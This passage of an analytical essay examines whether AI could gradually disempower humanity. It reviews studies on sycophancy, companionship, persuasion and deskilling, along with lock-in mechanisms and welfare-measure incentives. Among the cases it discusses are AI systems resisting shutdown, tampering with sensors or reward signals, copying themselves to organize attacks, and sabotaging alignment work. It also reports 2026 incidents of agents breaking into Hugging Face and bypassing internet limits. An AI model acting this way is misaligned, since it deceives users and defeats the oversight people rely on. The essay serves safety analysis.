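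These figures have several weaknesses. The researchers saw only single conversations and couldn't tell if a person regretted something a week later, so they regard their counts of actual harm as a lower bound. The classifier is also rough. It came within one level of human raters in over 95% of cases, but the scale has only four levels, and rating a moderate case as severe still counts as within one level. And people who ask an AI to confirm a conspiracy may have believed in it already.

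Experiments can better separate cause from effect. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, first measured the behaviour of 11 language models, including GPT-5. When people asked for general advice, the models endorsed what the person had done 47% more often, on average, than human advisers did. The researchers also used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The community had judged all of these posters to be in the wrong, but the models cleared them in 51% of cases. Reddit voters aren't always right, but their mistakes alone are unlikely to explain such a large gap.

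Cheng and colleagues then had 800 people each discuss a real conflict from their past with a version of GPT-4o instructed to treat the person's behaviour as either justified or unjustified. After eight exchanges, people who had talked to the flattering version rated themselves about one point more in the right, on a 7-point scale, than people who had talked to the critical one. They were also about half a point less willing to apologize or make amends. Yet they rated the quality of the answers 9% higher and their likelihood of using the model again 13% higher. People called the flattering version objective or fair about as often as the critical one, so they don't seem to have noticed the flattery.

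The experiment compared an AI that flatters with an AI that criticizes, so it can't show how far the flattery moved people from what they would have thought without any AI. Some of the difference may come from criticism making people too hard on themselves. The experiment also measured people's intentions right after one conversation, not whether fewer of them later apologized.

### Do people benefit from the AI companions they want?

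People can want something without enjoying it, as psychologists know from research on addiction, so returning every day to a warm and agreeable chatbot doesn't necessarily mean that someone benefits from it. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, tested whether people can come to want AI companionship without enjoying it.

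The researchers changed the behaviour of the language model Llama-3.1-70B using a steering vector, a pattern of numbers added to a model's internal activity. Adding the vector made the model seek a relationship with the user by joking, claiming to have feelings and showing personal interest. Subtracting it made the model cold and formal. The researchers randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to one of five strengths, from very cold to very warm, and to either emotional or political topics. Participants talked to their model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

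In the first session, people found the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth session the gap had shrunk to 4 points, partly because people had tired of the warm versions and partly because they had come to like the cold ones more. Yet people grew more attached to the warm versions. Their sadness at the end of conversations was 6 points higher on average than with the cold versions and grew faster over the month. People with a warm model also scored nearly 6 points higher on their intention to seek AI companionship in future, while their feeling that the AI understood them declined.

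Using a warm model instead of a cold one for four weeks had no measurable effect on emotional health. The estimate was zero, with a margin of error of 0.05 standard deviations either way, which rules out all but very small benefits or harms. The model's warmth also had no clear effect on loneliness or social connection. Mood improved slightly more after conversations with a warm model, but this effect shrank over the month.

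Kirk and colleagues also sorted participants by how their ratings changed over time. About 23% grew more attached to the AI while liking it less, which the researchers regard as an early sign of dependency, and 14% liked it more without growing attached. They estimate that having a warm model instead of a cold one raises the share of people who show the dependency pattern by about 4 percentage points, or one person in 23, so warmth explains only a small part of the 23%. The increase is about 9 points, or one person in 11, when warm models are combined with emotional topics, as they usually are in companion apps.

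"Dependency" may be too strong a word for this. The researchers measured attachment mainly by sadness, and most of the increase came in the last week, when people knew they were about to lose the model. People can be sad to lose something without depending on it. Still, the study matters for Christiano's argument because it shows how a proxy can mislead. Developers usually collect people's preferences from single conversations, where warm models have their greatest advantage.

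*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports another four-week trial, run jointly by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab. The researchers asked 981 adults to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. They randomly assigned each person to a text, neutral voice or engaging voice version, and to a type of conversation topic.

On average, participants were slightly less lonely after the four weeks, but they also spent slightly less time with other people. Everyone in the trial used a chatbot, so either change could be due to the season or to holidays. People who used it for longer each day ended up lonelier, less sociable and more emotionally dependent on it, even after the researchers adjusted for their starting scores. But participants chose how long to talk, so some may have talked more because they were getting lonelier. Among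 people who spent the same amount of time with the chatbot, those who used voice were slightly less lonely and dependent than those who used text, but this difference faded with heavy use.

The two trials found different effects for personal topics. In the trial by Fang and colleagues, people given personal topics became slightly less dependent than people who could choose what to talk about. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, emotional topics raised reliance on the AI by almost 9 points compared with political ones. The trials used different measures and comparison groups, which may explain the disagreement. For now, it's hard to say that personal conversation itself makes people dependent.

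### Can AI change people's minds better than people can?

Unlike the chatbots in these trials, a system that optimizes a measure based on people's opinions might try to persuade them, and recent results suggest that it would be good at it. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments comparing several leading models with increasingly skilled human persuaders.

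In the first experiment, British participants rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, chatted by text with a human or an AI for around 14 minutes, and rated it again. The human debaters had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the issues, were paid to research them for about eight hours, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Many of them returned for a second experiment after the researchers had coached them using the AI that had beaten them and shown them what it would have written in their place.

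| Persuader | Shift in opinion, compared with a neutral chat (percentage points) | AI's lead over this group (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

Among people who had opposed the policy, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24% to 34% for the human groups. In the last experiment, the AI was also more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising donations to the charity Save the Children. This matters because the participants gave real money, whereas changing an answer on a 100-point scale costs nothing.

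The AI's main advantage seems to be speed. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human length and speed, it did only as well as the coached debaters. The AI gives people more facts and arguments than a human opponent can type, and doesn't seem to have found a secret weakness in the human mind.

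If a chatbot gives people true facts and they weigh them, that is ordinary persuasion, because manipulation has to bypass or exploit a person's reasoning. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) studied whether it helps to tell people that a chatbot intends to persuade them, and found that 95.7% of the chatbot's claims passed a threshold for accuracy. A 2025 study by Hackenburg's team had found that the most persuasive models and prompts also produced less accurate claims. The newer result comes from only one model, but it suggests that a chatbot can persuade people without misleading them much.

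True claims can still give a one-sided picture, and few people could check 300 words of claims in the middle of a chat. Telling people about the chatbot's intent made it less persuasive in that study, so people can protect themselves to some extent if they know what a chatbot is trying to do, but in Christiano's scenario they would often not know.

It's less clear whether an AI persuades better if it knows the person. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) reviews conflicting results. One team found that messages tailored to a reader's psychological profile were much more persuasive, while Hackenburg's 2025 study found only small effects. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, giving the model a memory of earlier conversations mostly had no effect. If general arguments work on nearly everyone, an assistant like Nadia's could skip much of the early work of learning what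 influences her.

However, the AI in these experiments had instructions to persuade, and people rated their opinions right after the conversation. The experiments show what AI can do in a text conversation with someone who has agreed to take part. In everyday life, people can close the window, and a rival campaign can use the same technology to argue the opposite.

### Do people lose abilities when AI does the work?

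People can also lose agency without anyone influencing their opinions, because they stop practising skills they need. Deskilling means losing an ability because a machine exercises it instead. Sharma and colleagues point out that this doesn't always reduce agency. Someone who can no longer navigate by the stars but has GPS can still get where they want to go. Deskilling matters when people need the lost skill to understand their situation, judge it or act on it, or when the machine might stop working.

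The best-known evidence comes from medicine. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish clinics that had introduced an AI system for spotting adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. They compared only the colonoscopies that doctors did without the AI, in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% to 22.4%.

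A drop of 6 percentage points in such a short time would be serious, since these were experienced doctors and a missed adenoma can become cancer. But the researchers didn't randomly assign anyone to use the AI. The patients or the doctors' workload may have changed between the two periods, and the study covered only 19 doctors and 1,443 examinations without AI. The result is weak evidence about doctors in general, but it justifies running a randomized trial.

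Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2025) ran a randomized trial with nearly a thousand high-school students in Turkey who were practising mathematics, reported in *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning*. Some students had a chatbot much like ordinary ChatGPT, others had a version that gave teacher-designed hints instead of answers, and a control group had only their books and notes. The ordinary chatbot raised practice scores by 48%, and the hint-giving version raised them by 127%.

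The students then took an exam without any AI. Those who had practised with the ordinary chatbot scored 17% lower than the control group, although they didn't think they had learned less. Those who had used the hint-giving version did about as well as the control group. A school that judged the two chatbots by practice scores would have approved of both. With the ordinary chatbot, practice scores rose while learning fell, which is a small, real example of a proxy improving while the thing it stands for gets worse.

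It also shows that the damage depends on the AI's design. A better design can improve learning. In *AI tutoring outperforms in-class active learning*, Kestin, Miller and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 194 physics students at Harvard to learn a topic either in a well-taught class or at home with an AI tutor, then swapped the groups for the next topic. They wrote the tutor's solutions in advance and instructed it to take students through one step at a time. Students learned more than twice as much with the tutor, in less time. The trial covered only two lessons at a very selective university, and it tested students straight afterwards, so it doesn't show how much they remembered later. Still, the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that AI help always weakens people.

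### From some users to a whole society

The harms in these studies affect some people over weeks or at most months. The "whimper" scenario would require a loss of agency that reaches nearly everyone and that people can't undo. The evidence would point in that direction only if the effects spread and built up instead of fading.

A third of the participants in the trial by Kirk and colleagues had used AI for company, social interaction or emotional support in the previous year, but only 8% did so weekly and 4% daily. The researchers also tested 100 models released from 2023 to 2025 and found that relationship-seeking behavior increased by almost one point a year on a ten-point scale. If a chatbot had 100 million conversations a day, even the low rate that Sharma and colleagues found would mean about 76,000 conversations a day with severe potential for false beliefs.

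Sharma and colleagues also examined more than 500,000 conversations that users rated between late 2024 and late 2025. Moderate and severe potential for disempowerment became more common, especially from around June 2025. This was partly because people discussed riskier topics, but the rates also rose within those topics. Signs of actual harm increased over the summer and then fell.

The trend may not reflect what happened to users in general. As models get better at basic tasks, people may submit fewer ratings about failed tasks, so troubled conversations would make up a larger share of the ratings even if their number stayed the same. Users may also have become more willing to talk about their problems. The researchers couldn't separate these explanations.

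Whether the effects build up is even less certain. Sharma and colleagues argue that they do, because someone who acts on a false belief ends up in a situation the belief has shaped and makes the next decision from there. This is plausible, but their data consist of single conversations, which can't show whether effects build up. The trial by Kirk and colleagues, which followed people for a month, had mixed results. Attachment grew, but people also came to like the warm models less and the cold ones more, even though nobody had designed the cold ones to please them.

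None of these studies comes close to testing for a permanent loss of agency across a population. Such a test would require following large numbers of people for years and comparing them with similar people who don't use AI. The trial by Fang and colleagues lacked such a comparison group, and one will be harder to find the longer researchers wait.

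## Could people notice and reverse it?

The slow routes from the whimper lead to extinction only if nobody corrects the problem for a very long time. Even if people had so few children that each generation was half the size of the one before, eight billion people would take 23 generations, or nearly 700 years, to dwindle to fewer than 1,000.

Over that many generations, even a small chance of correction adds up. If each generation had a 10% chance of reversing the decline for good, the chance that all 23 would fail would be only about 9%. With a 1% chance per generation, it would be about 79%. This treats each generation's chances as independent, which is too optimistic, since people who have lost the skills or desire to change course can't easily pass them on. But it shows that slow extinction requires both a bad mistake and a society so locked in that its chance of correcting the mistake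 stays close to zero for centuries.

### Five ways to get stuck

Clarke suggests five mechanisms that could lock people in once AI systems run a very large part of the economy. Short-term incentives, regulatory capture and genuine ambiguity would delay a correction even if some people saw the need for one. Dependency on the AI systems and opposition from them could then make the delay permanent.

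Short-term incentives cause trouble when everyone would gain from restraint but whoever holds back first loses out. Clarke imagines a police chief who realizes that the department's crime-predicting algorithm is biased against people of colour. Hiring staff to deal with the bias would cost more than the algorithm, and reported crime would probably rise, so the chief keeps using the algorithm. Rohin Shah, an AI alignment researcher, doubted the example in a comment under the post, arguing that if the algorithm really does lower both crime and costs, people might prefer it even after careful thought. Clarke accepted this, but added that using such algorithms now could entrench them, and that they could do more harm as they become more capable.

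Regulatory capture happens when regulators end up serving the businesses they are supposed to control. A chief executive whose profits depend on an AI system has good reason to lobby against limits on it. Clarke's example is Facebook, which spent $17 million lobbying the US government in 2019, when it faced possible new regulation.

It can be hard to tell whether things are going well, because people really are better off for a while. Someone who thinks they are can point to rising incomes and satisfaction scores, while someone who disagrees may have only a vague sense that life could be better. Ngo (2026), in *Economic efficiency often undermines sociopolitical autonomy*, describes a similar imbalance in economic policy. Gains in efficiency are usually easy to see and count, but autonomy, which he roughly defines as the ability to survive and pursue your plans even when others work against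 you, is much harder to measure. One of his examples is free trade, which brought economic benefits but left even most US military supply chains dependent on Chinese production. People had pointed this out for years, yet Ngo thinks mainstream economists mostly failed to take it into account. If he is right, people can notice a loss of autonomy and still let it continue.

Dependency means society can no longer function without the systems. Clarke illustrates this by imagining research showing that electricity will eventually make our future worse. People would look for ways to modify the grid, and some would try to refute the research, but they almost certainly wouldn't give up electricity. Deskilling would make dependency worse. If AI systems did most of the work of doctors and lawyers, society would probably save money by closing most medical and law schools, and then nobody would have the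 skills to take over the work again.

The AI systems could oppose a reversal in two ways. In the milder one, which needs no plan, they keep improving the figures that people use to judge whether something is wrong, so fewer people think anything is. In the other, they resist correction because being switched off would lower their scores. How far they could go depends on how general they are. A police system that minimizes complaints by the end of each day has no reason to run a long campaign against complaining, though it might better protect people who don't complain. A more general system could divide its opponents, cut funding for research into better objectives, or undermine the leaders of a movement to shut it down.

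Shah thought that dependency and opposition were the main reasons to expect lock-in, and the historical record supports him. Incentives, lobbying and ambiguity delayed action on climate change, but the physics of the climate, rather than these mechanisms, makes some of the damage irreversible. Farming is a better example of lasting dependency. Clarke cites the view that it made life worse for thousands of years through epidemics, hard labour and a poorer diet, though researchers disagree about some of the evidence. Communities couldn't go back because their populations had outgrown what hunting and gathering could support, and because farmers outnumbered and displaced the remaining hunter-gatherers.

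Farming shows that a change can trap people for far longer than 700 years. But farming trapped them by increasing their numbers, so a population can be stuck without shrinking.

### New Zealand

Clarke's closest precedent is the colonization of New Zealand, where the Māori lost control of their country within about a century. They were the only people living there in 1769, but by 1872 the British had a large say in the country's future.

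The British first used incentives, offering guns and metal tools in exchange for land. Each tribe had good reason to accept, since tribes without guns suffered terribly in the Musket Wars between Māori groups. But collectively, the tribes were giving up the basis of their power. In 1848 the British bought more than 30% of New Zealand for around 225,000 New Zealand dollars in today's money. More land meant more settlers, who could then dominate an agricultural economy.

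It was also hard to tell at first whether the arrangement was bad. Most early contact was peaceful, and trade made the Māori richer. About 540 chiefs signed the Māori version of the Treaty of Waitangi, knowing that it would bring more British settlers. Once the British were established, they broke agreements about how they would use the land, confiscated more of it under the New Zealand Settlements Act of 1863, and fought the Māori in the New Zealand Wars. Clarke writes that Māori values have since been one influence among many on the country's future, and not a particularly strong one.

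The case fits Christiano's scenario well in some ways. Each step was reasonable for the people who took it, real gains hid the loss, and the balance of power had shifted by the time the conflict was open.

However, the Māori did notice, and they fought. By then nobody was persuading them that all was well, and they lost because the other side was stronger. New Zealand is therefore good evidence that people can fail to reverse a loss of control, but not that they will fail to notice it. The British were also a rival population from outside who wanted land for themselves, whereas in the whimper scenario people would build the AI systems and initially own them.

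The Māori lost most of their power over their country's future but survived as a people, and their survival is the biggest difference for the question of extinction. It is some evidence that disempowerment can stop short of extinction, but it may not apply to AI, because AI systems don't need breathable air, clean water or farmland for themselves. British settlers did, so a country that suited them was also one where the Māori could live.

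### Would a half-aligned world last?

Carl Shulman, a researcher who studies the future of AI, objected in the comments under *What failure looks like* that a world between success and disaster would be unstable, so he expected the future to end up near one of those extremes. If people had fairly well-aligned AI, they would use it to build better-aligned AI and to undo problems such as the manipulation that comes from maximizing clicks on Facebook. If they had already lost the power to undo such problems, they would go on to lose almost all control.

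Davidson (2025) develops the same idea in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes on how people might lose control without any AI seeking power. He imagines millions of superintelligent systems working on alignment for years, each thinking more than 100 times as fast as a person. If they are aligned well enough to make some progress, each improvement helps with the next. If they aren't, the most likely reason nobody finds out is that they are deliberately sabotaging the work, in which case the danger is an ordinary AI takeover.

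A commenter called SoerenMind objected to Shulman's argument that half-aligned systems might aim at the wrong thing when people ask them to solve alignment, just as they do with other tasks. People would be safe if they could check the solutions, but if checking were that easy, they could probably have supervised the systems properly in the first place. Davidson allows for a similar exception, in which an AI doesn't care about solving alignment and simply produces work that earns a high score, without hiding anything or resisting oversight. He thinks people would probably notice this, but he isn't sure.

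The reply shows that a half-aligned world could last for a while. Lasting for centuries is much harder. The systems would have to stay bad enough to keep causing the problem, but never become good enough to help fix it or dangerous enough to take over, even while people and AI systems were trying to improve them.

Christiano largely agreed with Shulman about the timing. He expected a robot takeover soon after the events of Part I, perhaps within about a year, and said Part I was misleading about this because it described only the last period in which people could still have acted. He called its final sentence, about spreading through the stars, the most misleading part, so that sentence is even weaker evidence that people survive.

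If Shulman and Christiano are right, extinction through a slow decline in births or health becomes less likely, because the comfortable, managed stage wouldn't last long enough. But their argument also implies that a quick loss of everything is more likely if people fail. Shulman also described a patchwork in which AI systems take over the United States and China, Japan keeps control of its own AI systems and army, and both kinds of state continue to exist. Many people would then have lost control, but humanity would be safer from extinction than if a single system ruled everywhere.

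### Could AI help people see the problem?

Shah expected people to solve even the problem in Part I by default. In Christiano's story, human reasoning seems to stay about as strong as it is now while machine reasoning improves, but Shah thought people would naturally use powerful AI to improve their own reasoning.

This is possible, as the trials of AI tutors suggest, but people also have to choose the AI that helps them reason. In the study by Sharma and colleagues, users gave higher ratings to conversations in which they had adopted false beliefs. Davidson, trying to make the best case for a view he doubts, describes a possible market in which people come to prefer AI that flatters them and plays down the risks. In this scenario, developers stop offering truthful AI on certain topics because it makes them look bad. A minority keeps using truthful AI, but everyone else treats their warnings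 as attacks.

Davidson doesn't find this very likely, partly because AI has to be truthful wherever people can check it, and that truthfulness might carry over to other subjects. Employees of AI companies would also want honest advice for themselves. But someone replying to his post asked why political leaders so often appoint bad advisers today, when better ones are available. People could still ignore truthful AI, even though it would make the problem easier to see.

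Another objection is that people have often applied a new method too widely, seen that the results were silly, and stopped. George Dantzig, the mathematician who invented the simplex algorithm for finding the best solution under a set of limits, once used a computer to plan his diet. The first plan included 500 gallons of vinegar. When he removed vinegar, the next one included 200 bouillon cubes a day. After several more attempts, he gave up and ate a common-sense diet.

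The proxy in Dantzig's story failed harmlessly because his computer only gave advice and a diet with 500 gallons of vinegar was obviously wrong. In the whimper scenario, the systems act on their own and the results look good. Clarke also points out that farming and industry still needed people at most stages of production, whereas an economy run by AI would no longer need most people. Past successes at correcting technology are encouraging, but people achieved them while they still did most of the work and understood most of it.

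Some critics doubt that AI would favour easily measured goals. In a comment on Christiano's essay, the researcher Tobias Baumann argued that this tendency is a limitation of current machine learning, and that a generally intelligent system should be able to pursue goals that are hard to measure. The scenario itself strengthens this objection, because a system would have to anticipate creative opponents over months or years to hide police failures from every survey and journalist. A narrow program that only pushes up one number couldn't do that, and a system that could would probably also understand an instruction such as "keep people safe".

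Christiano agreed that AI doesn't have to favour measurable goals, and said he was describing what he thought was most likely to go wrong. A system could also understand what people want and still have learned to pursue the score, because developers mostly select systems by results they can measure. The chatbot that Williams and colleagues trained on ratings did something like this when it saved its harmful advice for the users who rewarded it. But if a general system works against what it knows people want, the scenario looks less like a slow accident and more like the takeover in Part II.

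### Could people wait until the harm appears?

Davidson thinks most work on gradual disempowerment can wait, because people will have time to study a gradual problem and respond to it with help from powerful AI, whereas an AI takeover or a coup may be too late to stop once it is obvious. Two other recent works express some of the same confidence. *All Watched Over* (2026) argues that power could well become concentrated in a few organizations or in AI itself, but that people, institutions and legislators can still choose otherwise. *Liberalism Forever* (2026) argues that drawing on economics, political science and law tends to make bad futures look less likely, though liberal institutions may need radical changes to cope with AI.

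Sahoo (2026) takes the opposite view in a workshop paper, *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance*. He argues that governments respond to visible crises and neglect risks that nobody sees. Each crisis draws money and experts away from prevention, and officials hand more decisions to AI to keep up. Eventually, too few people are left who could challenge those decisions.

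Sahoo turns this into a simple model. C is people's capacity to contest and change what AI systems recommend, and D is the share of decisions that officials hand over without deliberating. Every year,

C next year = C this year × (1 − 0.08 × D − 0.09 if the capacity goes unused)

If officials delegate everything and never use their own judgment, capacity falls by 17% a year. About 6% is left after 15 years and about 2% after 20. Sahoo puts the point of no return at 15 to 20 years, or 8 to 50 years when he varies the two rates. In his model, ordinary safeguards, such as a formal way to challenge decisions, delay that point but don't prevent it.

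These dates deserve little confidence. The equation doesn't let capacity grow, so it leaves out the possibility that people retrain, hire experts or take decisions back. Capacity therefore runs out eventually at almost any rate of delegation. Sahoo presents this shared endpoint as a sign that his conclusion is robust, but he built it into the model, so trying different rates can't test whether capacity would run out in reality.

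His historical evidence is also weak. He reports that US federal spending on prevention, adjusted for inflation, fell from $150 billion in 2007 to $92 billion in 2024 and never recovered after the financial crisis. He also says that prevention made up about 86% of total federal spending in 2007, which can't be right because the whole budget was in the trillions. He may have meant its share of the spending he classified, but without knowing how he sorted the programmes, it is hard to interpret the decline. He acknowledges that one country over one period isn't enough to validate the model.

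The basic idea is still reasonable, because officials do get more credit for handling a disaster than for preventing one, and expertise is easier to lose than to rebuild. But these facts don't imply that the loss is permanent.

Davidson's optimism has a different weakness. One reason he gives for why the people in charge might not cooperate to stop a gradual loss of control is that they aren't going to die. They would live well, though their descendants would lose a great future. He finds it much harder to believe that they would allow everyone to be killed. That might take many decades of cultural change, in which people came to see AI systems as worthy successors or refused to believe the warnings.

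This is a good reason to doubt routes to extinction that kill people who want to stay alive. It is a weaker reason to doubt extinction through falling births. If each generation lives comfortably but has fewer children, nobody faces an early death, so nobody has the selfish motive that Davidson relies on.

### The pauses of 2026

AI companies stopped some of their work in 2026 when it went wrong. In July, a large group of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking abilities. OpenAI then paused part of its training for two weeks, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Anthropic said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had halted outside tests of its models' hacking abilities and paused some riskier training for several weeks. In September, OpenAI stopped training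 its most capable models after an agent got around limits on its internet access, according to the Press Trust of India in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026).

These pauses are evidence against the claim that competition makes restraint impossible, because the companies gave up time in a very competitive market when no law forced them to. But the pauses were short or partial, and in each case there was something definite to find, such as a break-in or a connection that an agent shouldn't have made. Victims who know that something has happened and want it to stop are also very effective at raising the alarm. Hugging Face disclosed the July attack before OpenAI traced it to its own agents.

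In the "whimper" scenario, the person affected may be pleased, and the harm counts as success on the measures people watch. Christiano told Shulman he thought developers could probably build systems that avoid killing people, for example by training them to produce outcomes that look acceptable on video, but that the videos would still look fine after things had gone badly wrong. Shulman doubted that such training would prevent killing, since a system could also tamper with the camera. In either case, people watching the videos would see no reason to pause.

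The flattering version of GPT-4o is a closer test, and it is more encouraging, because OpenAI withdrew it quickly even though it had looked good before release. However, the flattery was obvious, the change was sudden, and OpenAI still had the previous version. A change spread over twenty years would have none of these advantages.

People could catch a slow change by measuring something that the systems aren't optimizing, much as the exam without AI showed what the Turkish students hadn't learned. Population size is an even simpler check, because births and deaths are among the easiest things to count. Unless the systems falsified the records, people would know that their numbers were shrinking, probably for centuries before extinction. They would die out only if they no longer minded the decline or could do nothing about it.

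## Would a system that optimizes human welfare measures keep people alive?

Population records would show a decline long before extinction, but that would help little if the systems running society had an incentive to let the population fall or to reduce it. Whether they have one depends partly on how the welfare measure is calculated. A system that maximizes the total satisfaction of living people gains from every extra person, while one that minimizes complaints would score best with no people.

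### Four kinds of measure

A simple test for any welfare measure is what happens to the score when one person disappears.

| Measure | Effect of losing one person | Score when nobody is left |
|---|---|---|
| Total satisfaction of living people, rated from 0 to 10 | Falls by that person's rating | Zero, the worst possible |
| Average satisfaction of living people | Rises if that person was below average | Undefined |
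| Number of complaints or crimes | Falls by whatever that person would have added | Zero, the best possible |
| Reading of a sensor that the system controls | None | Unchanged |

If eight billion people rate their lives at 6 on average, the total is 48 billion. If the population doubled and the average fell to 4, the total would rise to 64 billion. So a system that maximizes the total might make everyone's life worse in order to increase the population, which is the opposite of extinction.

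Maximizing a total doesn't fully protect people, though. On a scale from −5 to +5, a person at −2 lowers the total, and the system could raise it by removing them. The system also needs a definition of a person. If it only adds up the ratings it receives, a program that submits a 10 every week adds as much as a very happy person, without needing food. Donald Hobson noted in his comment under Clarke's post that a good definition of "human" is hard to specify.

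A system that maximizes average welfare, by contrast, can raise the average by removing the people who rate their lives lowest. Suppose ten people rate their lives at 2, 4, 5, 6, 6, 7, 7, 7, 8 and 8, an average of 6. Without the person at 2, the average rises to 6.4, and without the person at 4 as well, it rises to 6.75. It keeps rising until only the two people at 8 remain. Losing one of them wouldn't change the average, so the system has no reason to go further, but two people are too few to sustain the species.

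Removing people is an extreme way to raise an average, and there are usually easier ones. The system could leave unhappy people out of the survey, or influence them as Nadia's assistant influenced her. If it got all ten people to say 10, the average would already be 10, and it would gain nothing by removing anybody. A system that is very good at manipulating people therefore has less reason to remove them, at least under this kind of measure.

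A system scored on a person's average rating over time can also score higher if that person dies. Suppose Nadia rates every week of this year at 9, but an illness will keep her ratings at 5 all next year. If her assistant's score is the average of all the ratings she ever gives, the score is 7 if she lives through the second year and 9 if she dies just before it. If the developers keep the same question but count each missing rating as a zero, her death lowers the two-year average to 4.5, and the assistant has a strong incentive to keep her alive.

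Counts of bad events are the most dangerous kind of measure. The number of complaints, for example, equals the complaint rate times the population. In a city of a million people where one person in a hundred complains each year, there are 10,000 complaints a year. Halving either the rate or the population reduces this to 5,000. Hobson's example is an AI that is supposed to cure cancer and wipes out humanity so that nobody gets it.

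A count of deaths looks safer, because killing people adds to it. But everyone who is born dies eventually, so preventing a birth also prevents a death. Imagine a country of 10 million people with 100,000 births a year, where everyone lives to exactly 100:

| What happens | Deaths in the first year | Deaths over 200 years |
|---|---|---|
| Births continue | 100,000 | 20 million |
| Births stop | 100,000 | 10 million |
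| The system kills everyone at once | 10 million | 10 million |

After one year, killing everyone makes the figures much worse, while stopping births doesn't change them. After 200 years, both have halved the number of deaths and left the country empty. A system that has to minimize deaths over a very long period would therefore lower its total by preventing births, unless it could stop people dying altogether, which would lower the total further. Preventing births wouldn't help a system meet a yearly target, and most real targets cover a year or less.

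A system that optimizes sensor readings of human welfare can stop needing people. Suppose keeping everyone content enough for a perfect score takes 100 units of effort a year, while corrupting the sensors to show that score takes 300 units once and 1 unit a year after that. (This is an AI tampering with its own reward signal rather than wireheading.) From the fourth year on, corruption has taken less effort in total. Once the sensors are corrupted, people can't raise the score, but they can still lower it by repairing the sensors. If they have a 1% chance of doing this each year, the chance that they do it at least once in a century is about 63%. The system therefore has a reason to stop them from making repairs, but it has a reason to kill them only if that is easier than controlling them.

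METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, reported in August 2026 that the agents that broke into Hugging Face seemed to be mainly trying to understand how their test was scored. This shows that agents can target a scoring system, but it gives almost no evidence about whether such agents would keep people alive.

Christiano's examples are different kinds of measures. Surveys usually report life satisfaction as an average, reported crime is a count, and wealth on paper is a figure in an account, much like a sensor reading. Companies can make a profit by selling to one another, without human customers. A real society would pursue all of these measures at once, and they conflict, since fewer people means less crime but also less spending. So the arithmetic isn't enough to predict what would happen to the population, but it does show that a measure of human welfare can give a system no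 reason to keep any humans alive.

### Bostrom's smiling faces

Bostrom made a related point in *Superintelligence* (2014) about what he called "perverse instantiation", where an AI achieves its goal in a way its programmers never intended. John Danaher retells one of his examples for the IEET, a think tank concerned with new technologies. An AI with the goal of making people smile paralyses their faces into smiles. If the programmers forbid it to interfere with facial muscles, it stimulates the part of the brain that controls those muscles instead. An AI with the goal of making people happy might wirehead them, using electrodes in their pleasure centres to keep them in permanent bliss.

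Katja Grace's reading guide to that part of the book, *Superintelligence 12*, lists perverse instantiation among the "malignant" failures, which it defines as those that involve human extinction. But Bostrom's examples wouldn't cause extinction by themselves. The AI would need people's faces to produce smiles and their living brains to produce bliss, so it would have to keep them fed and healthy. People would die out only if something else happened, for example if the AI found that it could satisfy its goal with artificial faces, or used up what people need to live while pursuing it.

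The examples still show why adding a rule for each bad outcome may not work. Each new rule rules out one method, and the AI then uses the next best one. Christiano's scenario is much the same, except that the goals are ordinary targets such as profit or public safety, many systems pursue them at once, and the early results are good.

### Could developers simply rule out killing?

Most developers would try to keep their systems from killing people, and Christiano thought they would probably succeed. In the discussion under *What failure looks like*, he told Shulman that much of the AI safety debate is about how to give an AI an objective that stops it from killing everyone, which he didn't consider the important or interesting part of the problem. Anyone can understand the question of whether robots are killing people, whereas the failures in Part I involve facts about the world that are too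 complicated for people to follow. He thought an AI would kill everyone only if it had developed its own goal during training, as in Part II.

Shulman objected that Christiano's writing led readers to imagine a future without robot armies. He argued that by that point any effective army would consist of machines. Systems with badly chosen goals would end up controlling or creating that military power and would take what people own, after which people couldn't fight back even if they all agreed to. He cited Dylan Matthews as a misled reader, because Matthews had written in Vox that the first scenario was about human irrelevance and didn't quite envision extinction. Christiano agreed that the article had misunderstood Part II, but he thought its account of Part I was more accurate.

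Shulman's warning that a system trained on videos could tamper with the camera came from Christiano's own earlier writing about an AI whose real aim is to make its sensors show good things. Such an AI can do this by improving the world or by controlling what the sensors receive. Controlling the sensors is much easier because a picture has to satisfy far fewer constraints than the world does. The AI might secretly help an outside attacker corrupt a camera, or copy itself to another computer and organize the attack from there.

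Christiano replied that he had described a problem and didn't think it was the most likely outcome. Most ways of corrupting a sensor involve intermediate steps, which leave hints that a weaker AI could recognize and penalize. He therefore expected people to avoid overt disasters such as corrupted sensors and mass killing, "at least for a long subjective time", even if they failed to solve alignment. He accepted that this protection would eventually break down.

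A "long subjective time" is measured by how much thinking and change take place. Christiano expected AI to make both extremely fast, so it may not be long in calendar time. Since he also thought that a robot takeover would follow within roughly a year, this protection might last only months.

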